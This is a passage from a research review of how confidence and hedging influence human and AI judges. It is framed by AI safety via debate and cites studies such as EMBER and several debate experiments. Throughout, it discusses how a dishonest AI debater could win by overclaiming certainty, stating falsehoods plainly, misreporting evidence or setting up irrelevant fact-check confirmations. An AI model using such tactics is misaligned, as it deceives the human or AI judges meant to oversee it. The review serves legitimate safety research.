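| 109 | Only the two accounts | 4.42 / 4.03 | 65% |
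| | Both named the right man | 4.79 / 4.10 | 74% |
| | Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 / 3.94 | 49% |

Participants excused the confident mistake almost completely because of the twin. The confident witness's credibility stayed slightly below its starting point, whereas Tenney and her co-authors had found no lasting loss. In the second group, a confident witness who turned out to have guessed lost credibility despite being right. Participants wanted confidence to match evidence, and the honest debater in the ship case would like the judge to demand the same.

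But participants changed their minds only after they got new information from outside the two accounts. When they had only the accounts, 139 of the 217 people in the two groups (64%) believed the confident witness, and a judge without access to the records stays at that stage. If the judge later caught the dishonest debater in a mistake, the debater could say that the records had seemed conclusive at the time. This is the same kind of excuse as the one about the twin, and the judge could not check it either.

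Both witnesses behind the 64% figure were confident about who caused the accident, the point they disagreed on. The hesitant witness hedged only about the passenger but still lost some support on that question. In the ship case, the honest debater hedges about the disputed fact itself. It could lose more support than the witness did, because the hedge concerns the answer itself, or less, because a judge may see why nobody could be sure.

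### Advice with and without feedback

Sah and colleagues compared people who could check an adviser with people who could not. They varied confidence and accuracy independently, so a confident adviser was no more likely to be right.

In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each stranger, participants spread their probability over 14 bands of about ten pounds, from 90 to 230 pounds. An adviser, who they believed had seen a full-body photograph, then named one band and a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates. More accurate estimates earned more lottery tickets for a $100 prize, under a rule related to the Brier score.

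Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who was either confident or hesitant and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisers claimed 85% to 100% confidence (95% on average), and hesitant ones claimed 25% to 35% (30% on average). For the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right, while inaccurate ones were always wrong by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, all advisers gave correct advice without stating their confidence, and participants got no feedback.

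The researchers measured the advisers' influence in two ways. At the end, participants rated statements such as "I trusted my advisor", which gave a credibility score. The researchers also calculated how far participants had moved towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 171 has moved 21 of the 30 pounds, a score of 0.7.

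With feedback, confidence raised credibility only for accurate advisers. Among them, confident advisers scored 4.00 and hesitant ones 3.67, while among inaccurate advisers, confident ones scored 2.23 and hesitant ones 2.84. Accurate advisers also moved people further than inaccurate ones did (0.84 compared with 0.54), but confidence made no significant difference to how far people moved.

The second study used five photographs and 377 participants. One group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, and another never found out. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, while a perfect estimate earned two tickets.

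| Feedback on the adviser | Participants | Credibility of confident / hesitant advisers | Movement towards confident / hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 3.40 / 3.62 | 0.72 / 0.63 |
| None | 131 | 3.54 / 3.20* | 0.93 / 0.60* |
| For sale | 126 | No significant difference | 0.77 / 0.54* |

When feedback was free, the results were much the same as in the first study. Accurate advisers moved people by 0.82 and inaccurate ones by 0.53. Participants again rated the confident, inaccurate adviser least credible (2.39, against 2.98 for the hesitant, inaccurate one). This time they did not rate an accurate adviser significantly lower for being hesitant (4.27, against 4.41 for a confident one).

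Without feedback, participants responded to an adviser's confidence but not to the adviser's accuracy. They moved 0.93 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.60 of the way towards a hesitant one, but about equally far towards accurate advisers (0.77) and inaccurate ones (0.79). Participants rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible when they had no feedback (3.54) than when they had seen the adviser succeed (4.41), yet they followed the advice about equally closely (0.89 and 0.84). A judge may therefore express reservations about a confident speaker and still do what the speaker recommends.

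Participants behaved roughly as if the advisers meant what they said. This was reasonable, because they had been led to expect well-informed advisers and knew of no reason for the advisers to exaggerate. Someone who took an adviser's 95% literally would put 95% of their probability on the adviser's band and leave the other 5% where it was, which is a movement of about 0.95. Participants moved by 0.93 in response to the confident advisers. By the same calculation, a hesitant adviser's 30% would justify a movement of only 0.30, but moving further made sense if that adviser's other guesses lay in nearby bands.

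When participants had to pay for feedback on their adviser, they bought less of it if the adviser was confident. Those with a confident adviser bought feedback for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs, compared with 1.58 for those with a hesitant adviser. Only 35% of the first group bought any, compared with 53% of the second. The adviser's actual accuracy made no difference to how often people bought feedback. Overall, 44% of participants bought feedback at least once, and participants accepted 22% of the offers.

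Among participants who never bought any, confident advisers had about twice the influence of hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among buyers, confidence made no difference (0.67 against 0.68). The researchers warn that the two groups may have differed from the start, because participants chose whether to buy. This problem does not apply to the effect of confidence on buying, because participants were randomly assigned their advisers.

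This is a problem for debates in which the judge could pay to check a claim, for example by hiring an expert. A judge who behaves like these participants would check the claim the honest debater is 70% confident in, and not the one the dishonest debater professes to be 99% sure of. Deciding in advance which claims to check, or picking them at random, would take that choice away from the judge.

Almost all participants in both studies were students in the United States, and they judged a harmless question for small prizes. The advice was written, and nobody could question the adviser. These two features make the setting less like a conversation, but they hardly reduce its resemblance to an AI debate with a passive judge.

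### A shortcut or a reasonable assumption

The studies support two explanations of why confidence persuades. Price and Stone propose that people use confidence as a mental shortcut, taking it as a sign of knowledge without much thought, even when they have evidence about accuracy. Tenney and her co-authors instead propose a presumption of calibration, in which people assume that speakers are about as confident as they should be until evidence shows otherwise.

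The explanations predict different reactions when a confident speaker turns out to be wrong. A listener using the shortcut may go on trusting the speaker, while one who had presumed calibration will mark the speaker down more severely than a hesitant speaker who made the same mistake. When claims cannot be checked, listeners never learn of such mistakes, and both explanations predict that they will favour the confident speaker. The presumption leads to this because a calibrated speaker who is 95% sure is more likely to be right than one who is 30% sure. The results from Sah and colleagues' group without feedback therefore cannot show which explanation is correct, but the verdict in the ship case is the same under either.

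If people merely presume that stated confidence matches accuracy, a judge who sees a debater's record of overclaiming in earlier debates should discount that debater's next claim of 99% confidence. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people do this. Sixty participants watched pairs of fictional advisers guess 120 times whether a certain kind of alien was in the left or the right picture, and saw the correct answer each time. Every 30 rounds they also saw a summary of how often each adviser had been right and how confident each had been. Then they placed 60 bets of their own without seeing the pictures. The two advisers disagreed on every bet, and the participants could go only by the advisers' answers and stated confidence.

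Half the participants saw a calibrated adviser and an overconfident one who was right just as often. They should have sided with the overconfident adviser only when that adviser was at least 15 percentage points more confident than the other. On average, they tended to side with whichever adviser was more confident, without correcting for overconfidence, though individuals varied widely. The other half saw a calibrated adviser and an underconfident one who was right just as often. They should have given the underconfident adviser more weight than that adviser's stated confidence suggested, but if anything they gave slightly less. When asked whom they would rather work with in future, 77% chose the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one.

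The participants had been paying attention. When two advisers were equally confident but one was right more often, participants favoured the better one by about 13 points, close to the ideal of 15, and 90% wanted to work with that adviser again. People apparently find it much easier to learn how often someone is right than how much to discount what someone says. Stanciu and Fiser think calibration still had some effect, because the more confident adviser had extra influence only when calibrated. With 30 people in each group, this is weak evidence.

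They also found that participants' reported certainty about each bet followed the confidence of the adviser they had sided with. The other adviser's confidence in the opposite answer made almost no difference. Neither explanation had predicted this. If a judge like this sided with an adviser who was 99% sure that the ship had not turned back, over one who was 70% sure that it had, the judge would be nearly certain that it had not. Averaging the two, as in the calculation for the ship, would instead give a 36% chance that it had.

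### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

The 11 studies in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) seem to contradict the other research. Their 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range or a probability, or who called one outcome "more likely". Advisers who said "probably" were an exception and did worse. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* gives the examples of a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, and a prediction that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points together. In direct choices between two advisers, people even tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice, according to Gaertig's dissertation,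 *(when) Do Consumers Prefer Uncertainty?*. In the 2023 follow-up, people followed advice at least as closely when it came with a confidence interval as when it did not.

Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared. A speaker who says "I am not sure" is describing their own knowledge, and listeners can take it as an admission of ignorance. Someone who knows a great deal about baseball could firmly say "There is a 57% chance", because that describes the game. Sah and colleagues' hesitant advisers stated low confidence in their own estimates, which is closer to saying "I am not sure". Price and Stone's advisers both gave probabilities, and the students preferred the higher ones. Together, the findings suggest that giving a probability does not in itself hurt a speaker, but that a listener who hears two probabilities may still prefer the more extreme one. The debaters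 in the ship case say 70% and 99%, so their case matches Price and Stone's comparison.

The kind of event may also matter. Everybody knows that a baseball game can go either way, so an adviser who is certain of the result sounds rash. A stranger's weight is already settled, and an adviser who has seen a better photograph might well know it. Rude (2023) proposed in a conference talk that this difference could reconcile the two groups of findings, since people distinguish between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to missing knowledge. The ship's fate was settled in the storm, and both debaters have read records that the judge has not. The judge could easily think that a competent reader of those records should know the answer, and take a debater's estimate of 70% as a sign that the debater had not read them well. The stock price findings fit this explanation less well, because students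 preferred the extreme adviser even though everyone knows that stocks are unpredictable.

An honest debater could avoid the penalty for sounding unsure without misstating anything. Instead of saying "I'm not sure, but it probably turned back", the debater could express the same belief as a confident statement about the evidence, such as "The records support a figure of about 70%, and nobody who has read them could honestly claim 99%". Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that people would receive the second version better, although the advisers in their experiments had no opponent to reply that the records prove the opposite.

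Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation itself seemed highly certain. Choosing reflective judges might therefore help the honest debater, but less so if they believe the records must contain a clear answer.

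### From advisers to known opponents

In the study by Sah and colleagues, each participant heard one adviser and could otherwise rely only on their own guess from a worse photograph. Even the hesitant advisers moved participants' guesses more than halfway toward the advice. Two opposing debaters cannot both have that much influence on a judge. The study shows that unchecked confidence makes a single claim more persuasive, but it did not test how a judge would divide their trust between a confident claim and a hesitant denial of it.

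The studies with two conflicting speakers partly fill that gap. Readers of the accident reports saw both witnesses' accounts, and 64% believed the confident one. Stanciu and Fiser's participants also heard both sides, and they took the advisers' stated confidence at face value. If a debate judge behaved like the readers of the accident reports, the honest debater would win about 36% of the debates in which only it hedged, and a debater rewarded for winning would learn to overclaim. But those readers were comparing two people who had seen the same accident and might both be sincere, and they had no reason to think that either witness wanted to defeat the other.

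A debate judge knows that each side wants to win, but none of these studies varied whether people knew this while holding the speakers' confidence fixed. Pulford and colleagues' remark about the car dealer suggests that knowing it would make people more sceptical. Sah and colleagues likewise expect advisers' incentives to affect trust, and Stanciu and Fiser suggest that people might correct for overconfidence better if they knew the advisers were competing. But buyers in the advice markets could see several sellers competing for their custom and still bought from the most confident. Stanciu and Fiser also cite a 2021 paper by Kurvers and colleagues whose title gives its conclusion, *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*.

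A judge's scepticism would help the honest debater only if the judge were more suspicious of the confident side, and people seem to be poor at telling when that is warranted. Tetterton and Warren (2005) showed 41 students videotaped testimony from two witnesses who seemed confident and two who did not. Some of the testimony was deliberately false. They concluded that relying on a witness's confidence can make people worse at detecting lies.

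## Experiments on AI models judging confident and hedged answers

Many debate experiments use language models as judges, and these models may not favor confident speakers as people do. Judge models give lower scores to answers that admit doubt, and some lower them heavily. But they give little credit for added certainty and usually rate a plain statement above an emphatic one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that the judge could work out or already had the answer to, so it may not apply to the ship case.

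### Adding doubt to a fixed answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that varies how certain an answer sounds without changing its content. It uses 20 phrases that express certainty, such as "I am confident", and 20 that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", all common in language model output. OpenAI's GPT-4o worked the phrases into existing answers, people checked the results, and five models then judged them.

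In the first task, the judge sees a factual question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and says whether the candidate is correct. The candidate's phrasing should not matter, because the judge only has to compare two answers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were phrased plainly, 90.1% when they sounded certain and 47.8% when they were hedged. Hedging also lowered its acceptance of wrong answers, from 53.2% to 12.8%. GPT-4o's acceptance of the same correct answers fell from 92.7% to 73.7% with hedging. The other three judges' acceptance rates changed by about five points or less, and one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. The drops were smaller for answers from Bing's chatbot, at 25.8 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.6 points for GPT-4o.

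The second task has no reference answer. The judge reads an instruction, such as to convert 5 seconds to milliseconds, and chooses which of two responses is correct. Each judge saw all 823 pairs of responses in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | Both plain | Truth hedged, falsehood confident | Truth hedged, falsehood plain | Truth plain, falsehood confident |
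|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 95.1 |

Every judge did worse when the truth was hedged and the falsehood confident, and Llama-3-8B did little better than chance. Every judge did even worse when the falsehood was stated plainly instead. Phrases like "absolutely certain" slightly hurt the answers that contained them. Before judges like these, the dishonest debater in the ship case should therefore leave out the 99% and say "The ship did not turn back", because a plain statement already sounds sure.

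How an answer expresses doubt may matter as much as whether it does. Most of EMBER's doubtful phrases describe the speaker's own ignorance, such as "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and none gives a probability. Like Gaertig and Simmons's participants, judge models may mark down "not sure" but not a stated probability. If so, an honest debater who says "70%" would lose less than these figures suggest. A judge may also treat "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but..." as a refusal to answer, which could explain why some judges rejected hedged answers that matched the reference.

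Warning in the prompt that such phrases may be deceiving helped, and so did having the judge reason step by step before its verdict, but neither solved the problem.

In the benchmark study, nine people also judged answers to 100 of the factual questions. Three saw plain versions of the answers, three saw confident versions and three saw hedged versions. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively, so phrasing made almost no difference. But they had the reference answer and only had to decide whether the candidate answer matched it. The result shows that people can ignore tone when they can check a claim. It is compatible with Sah and colleagues' finding that people without feedback relied heavily on an adviser's confidence.

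### When correctness does not settle the choice

Judges that were worse at the second task were generally also more sensitive to hedging. GPT-4o lost 3 points and Llama-3-8B lost 25 when a hedged truth was set against a confident falsehood. A judge may rely on phrasing when it can't tell which answer is right, but weaker models may also just be more easily distracted. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found the same pattern for cues unrelated to confidence. The more accurate of its eight judges changed fewer verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and stronger judges were also less swayed by meaningless padding.

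Another of EMBER's experiments avoids this ambiguity by using one judge throughout. Llama-3-70B compared the outputs of a stronger and a weaker GPT model on instructions where both, one or neither might be correct. It preferred the stronger model's output 58.6% of the time when neither was hedged, but 22.8% of the time when the stronger model's output was hedged, a fall of about 36 points. When one response was right and the other wrong, hedging the right one had reduced the same judge's preference for it by only 16.5 points. Hedging therefore had about twice the effect when correctness did not always settle the choice. In the ship case the judge can't use correctness at all, so the effect could be even larger, though the experiment does not show this.

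### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a setup closer to a debate, using questions from TruthfulQA, where wrong answers often repeat popular misconceptions. One model received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a wrong answer and argued for it forcefully and emotionally, under instructions to show no doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A third model read both in random order, picked one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. The same model family filled all three roles. The experiment used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards.

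The "persuasion override rate" is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna graph the results for the five models but don't state the rates in the text. They conclude that even small models can persuade a judge to pick the wrong answer, often with high confidence.

Agarwal and Khanna's main measure gives more weight to mistakes the judge is sure of. The weight of a verdict is the judge's confidence rating, as a fraction of 5, times the larger of the probabilities that the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B". In their example, the judge wrongly accepts that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would be deadly. It rates its confidence at 4 out of 5 and the larger probability is 0.92, so the weight is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The weighted rate is the total weight of the wrong verdicts divided by the total weight of all verdicts. Suppose the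 judge also got three questions right, with a weight of 0.40 each. The plain override rate would be 1/4, or 25%, and the weighted rate would be 0.736 / (0.736 + 1.20), or 38%. A weighted rate above the plain one means that the judge was, on average, surer when it was wrong than when it was right.

Both sides had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. The weighted rate was generally lowest at 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed low for Phi-4, while for the Llama and Granite models it was higher at 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest, but did not test, that very short answers give the judge too little detail to recognise the truth and that long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Because both limits changed together, the experiment also can't show whether a long false answer is more persuasive than a short true one.

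The experiment also can't show how much confidence contributed. The false side was emotional as well as certain, and the true side was neutral but did not hedge. No model argued for the falsehood in a neutral tone, so we don't know how often the judge would have been wrong anyway. A judge that already believed the misconception would have picked it in any tone, while one that knew the right answer could check the claims against it. The content of the arguments may also have misled the judge more than their style did. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that when models judged answers about images, ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much on average as deliberate persuasion.

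Agarwal and Khanna's results on finance questions are encouraging for honest debaters. The weighted rate was low for these questions, and their example is about the future of a share price that has been rising for years. The correct answer is that it could rise or fall, and the false one is that it should keep rising. Judges seem to have done fairly well on such questions, where the uncertain answer is the true one. But a judge can know in general that share prices are unpredictable, and has no such knowledge about the shipping records.

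### Models that try to persuade each other

Another kind of debate has no judge, and the models discuss a question until they agree. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) tested this with two open models, Qwen3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and stated its confidence. The other looked for flaws, and if it disagreed, they exchanged replies for up to four turns in total. Either could change its answer. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%.

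The models conceded more often when their opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert can't tell whether the stated confidence itself was persuasive or whether the confident critics had better arguments. Question difficulty may also contribute, since the models were more confident on easier questions, where a critic is also more likely to be right. The models' confidence also came partly from the prompt, which told the first speaker to be more self-confident because the models had doubted their answers and taken much longer to respond in early trials.

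Before the debate, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. After criticism, models that kept their answers stayed as confident as before, and those that switched to their opponent's answer were often more confident in it than they had been in their own.

Even so, debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Each question contained the information needed to solve it. A critic could therefore point to a specific mistake in the logic or arithmetic, and the other model could follow the correction, which is not possible in the ship case.

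The models also had no reason to mislead each other, so they were more like the partners Pulford and colleagues studied than like rival debaters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that ordinary discussions between models lack explicit, calibrated statements of confidence. Adding such statements is better suited to models with a shared aim than to debaters rewarded for winning.

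Perhaps a judge could ignore how confident the debaters say they are and measure their confidence inside the model. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *The Confident Liar*, although despite the title neither debater was assigned to lie. One model argued for a particular range of marks for an essay, a second criticised that argument, and a third chose the mark. The researchers recorded the probability that each debater assigned to every word or word fragment it wrote, as a measure of internal confidence. A separate judge model rated the reasoning and flagged critical failures.

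Internal confidence predicted failure fairly well for the first debater but only weakly for the critic. Given a randomly chosen failed argument and a randomly chosen sound one, a test based on confidence would identify the failed one about 80% of the time for the first debater and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence was also about twice as strongly related to the rated quality of the reasoning for the first debater as for the critic.

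These figures compare internal confidence with another model's opinion of the reasoning. They don't measure whether confident arguments led to the correct mark. Keramati and colleagues propose a wider study that includes mathematics and factual questions. A more basic problem with using this measure to catch liars is that word probabilities show how predictable the wording was to the model, and a model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

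### Judges from 2024 and 2026

EMBER's judges are old, and such cues might affect newer ones less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge chose between a better and a worse answer, before and after the researchers added a cue that should not matter. Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted those changes. If a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 when the cue is added and 4 in 100 when the same prompt is repeated, the cue's effect is 6 in 100. The table shows the main results on this scale.

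| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Range of the five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| A claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| A famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
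| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |

The 2026 judges hardly react to the order of the answers, claimed majorities or model names. They are no better than GPT-4o at ignoring emotional tone, and they react more strongly to padding and citations on the better answer. Emotion, citations and padding all make the newer judges less likely to choose an answer. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median 2026 judge chose it 30% of the time, down from 97%. An invented citation on the better answer cut that share from 67% to 31%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, tended to favour answers with citations.

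This makes the emotional language in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment harder to interpret. If their small judges reacted as these larger ones did, the emotional language made the false side less persuasive, and something else in its arguments must have made up for it.

In Lukassen and colleagues' test of tone, however, both answers reached the correct result and the better one was only clearer, so the figures don't describe choices between truth and falsehood. Rewriting the better answer in an angry or fearful tone may also have made it less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable. It could also be reasonable to distrust the invented citations, some of which were implausible.

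The comparison also covered irrelevant personal details, notes about a speaker's identity and faulty reasoning, but not hedging or stated confidence. A fearful tone comes closest to hesitation, but sad and angry tones changed about as many verdicts, so the result for fear doesn't show how judges respond to doubt in particular. The newer judges may dislike all showy language, including loud claims of certainty. That would help the honest debater against an opponent who blusters, but not against one who calmly states a falsehood.

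Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Most cues mainly changed verdicts that were close calls. Excluding emotional tone and citations on the better answer, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. A judge with no access to the shipping records would start near 50%, where a small influence is enough to decide the verdict.

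A cue can also change a judge's probability without changing its verdict. When the researchers added a citation, an emotional tone or a claimed majority, or swapped the answers, the typical decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts. A debater rewarded with the judge's probability would gain or lose from these shifts, and training could teach it to respond to them.

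### Questions the judge model cannot know

No 2026 experiment appears to have varied hedging alone on questions whose answers the judge model could not know. The closest debate experiment used human judges and tested other features of style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one of 68 AI-written debates about a detective story. The judges learned about the case only from the debaters, who were told to keep to the facts of the story.

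In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to exploit people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the effect of style could be measured separately from the effect of being right. Rewriting moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically reliable on its own. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six judge models, so an unselected rewrite would probably have a smaller effect.

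The same design would work for hedging. Researchers could invent events that no model has read about, write two opposite accounts of each, and add doubt first to one account and then to the other. A judge that ignored the doubt would choose the hedged account half the time, averaged over both versions, so any difference from 50% would measure the effect of hedging. Researchers could also compare "I'm not sure" with "70%". EMBER does not make this comparison, which matters most for the honest debater in the ship case.

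## Debate experiments in which the judge lacked the evidence

No published debate experiment appears to have compared stated doubt with stated certainty while keeping the arguments the same. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 are still relevant to the ship case because their judges had little or no access to the evidence. In one, the side with the true answer won nearly every time before the more capable of two judges. In another, it won little more than half the time.

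### Debates about invented continents

In a small 2026 experiment, an AI model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, histories and unresolved problems. It also wrote 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Because the continents were fictional, no judge could already know the answers. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read a description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read only the debate. Three debates on each question gave 318 judgments per condition.

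In some conditions the judge could check a claim by asking another model, which had the description, whether the text supported it. That model replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the side with the wrong answer won.

| Number of fact checks | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 judgments) | 0.0% | – |

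With no checks, the larger judge made six mistakes in 318 debates. This is consistent with the theoretical result that no rule can guarantee better than even chances without verification, because that result applies to a dishonest debater that plays as well as possible, and these debaters did not.

The published sample debate suggests why. The debaters argue over whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact. The debater with the right answer says the blockade strengthened it, because the Compact learned to smelt iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The opponent accepts both facts but replies that iron output is a misleading measure and that the revenue loss was temporary. It could have claimed that toll revenue had risen by 60%, and a judge without fact checks could not have told that this was false. Because the debaters agreed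 on the figures, the judge could accept them and ask which answer they favored. The dishonest debater in the ship case is under no such restraint and can misreport what the records contain.

The answers themselves may also have given the judge a hint. In the sample, the right answer includes a date and a percentage, and the wrong one includes neither. No judge saw the two answers without a debate, so the experiment can't show how much the debate contributed.

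In the sample debate, both debaters speak assertively, one saying it firmly believes its answer and the other that it strongly disagrees. The experimenter had asked for questions whose answers involved some genuine uncertainty, but the debater with the right answer mentions none. If the other debates were similar, the 1.9% comes from debates in which both the correct and the incorrect debater sounded confident.

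Surprisingly, giving the judges a few fact checks made both of them less accurate. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. Sometimes the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the truthful side, and the fact checker rejected it. In one case the judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed", but the checker said "no", which damaged the truthful side's case. At other times the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the side with the wrong answer, got a "yes", and concluded that this side had the better argument. Faulty rejections accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, and irrelevant confirmations for about 80% of the smaller judge's.

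A better fact checker could prevent many of the faulty rejections. Irrelevant confirmations are harder to deal with because a dishonest debater can produce them on purpose, for example by volunteering the correct phase of the moon in the ship case. Irrelevant confirmations can also sway people. More of Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants believed the confident witness after learning that both witnesses had named the passenger correctly.

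Checks of this kind would also put an honest, uncertain debater at a disadvantage. No shipping record contains the sentence "there is a 70% chance that the ship turned back", so a checker would have to answer "not addressed" to that debater's main claim. The dishonest debater could get a "yes" for any single entry that happened to support its side.

### People judging unfamiliar science

The debates about fictional continents had AI judges, but Carro and colleagues used human ones. In five experiments in 2026, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments such as mirror life and exascale computing. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded research and then given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns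 of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to use outside sources, so participants could compare the arguments only with each other and with what they already knew. The debaters' instructions forbade them to concede or abandon their statement, which left little room for expressing doubt.

Ninety-two people judged an ordinary debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading it to 57.6% afterwards. Of the 23 who changed their answer, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one. That is 83% of the changes, compared with the 59% or so expected if people had changed their answers at random, since 54 of the 92 had started out wrong. The debates therefore helped, but by less than the 16-point rise suggests.

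Consultancy, in which a single speaker argues without an opponent, did not improve accuracy. The 80 people in that experiment went from 51.3% to 48.8% accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. Among those who read a debate, confidence rose only from 58 to 68. The ship case does have an opponent, but one that says "70%" may restrain the judge's confidence less than one that flatly contradicts the falsehood.

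Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often than judges overall. Across the ordinary debates and the experiments in which people went on to discuss the case, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% among people who put their confidence at 85 or more. The researchers also formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. A simple majority was right in 45 of the 72 groups (62.5%), and giving more weight to confident voters raised this to 47 (65.3%).

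Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models evidently knew many of the answers before they read anything, so their results are weak evidence about judges who cannot know the answer. The small models also reacted strongly to the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second.

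The researchers also had panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discuss a debate after reading it. They gave each judge a true or a false background belief about the topic. Judges in the minority yielded to the majority 29.3% of the time if they had the true belief and 21.1% of the time if they had the false one, even though those with the true belief had reported slightly more confidence (81.5 against 78.7) and faced less confident majorities.

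This is weak evidence that falsehoods persuade better than truths. After correction for the number of tests, a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from several different models, where 11% of minority judges abandoned the right answer and 28% abandoned the wrong one. The figures also concern judges discussing a debate with one another, not debaters trying to win. At most, they suggest that greater confidence does not protect a correct judge from a mistaken majority.

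### Judges with strong opinions

Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) could test the debaters' claims more thoroughly than judges in the other experiments. The researchers recruited 68 people with firm views about COVID-19, half of whom accepted the scientific mainstream and half of whom were sceptical of it. The participants judged 121 factual claims, for example about how well homemade masks block viruses. Copies of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true or false and cited scientific sources, and judges could question them between rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the 448 debates and the 448 consultancy sessions.

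| Judges' prior view | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

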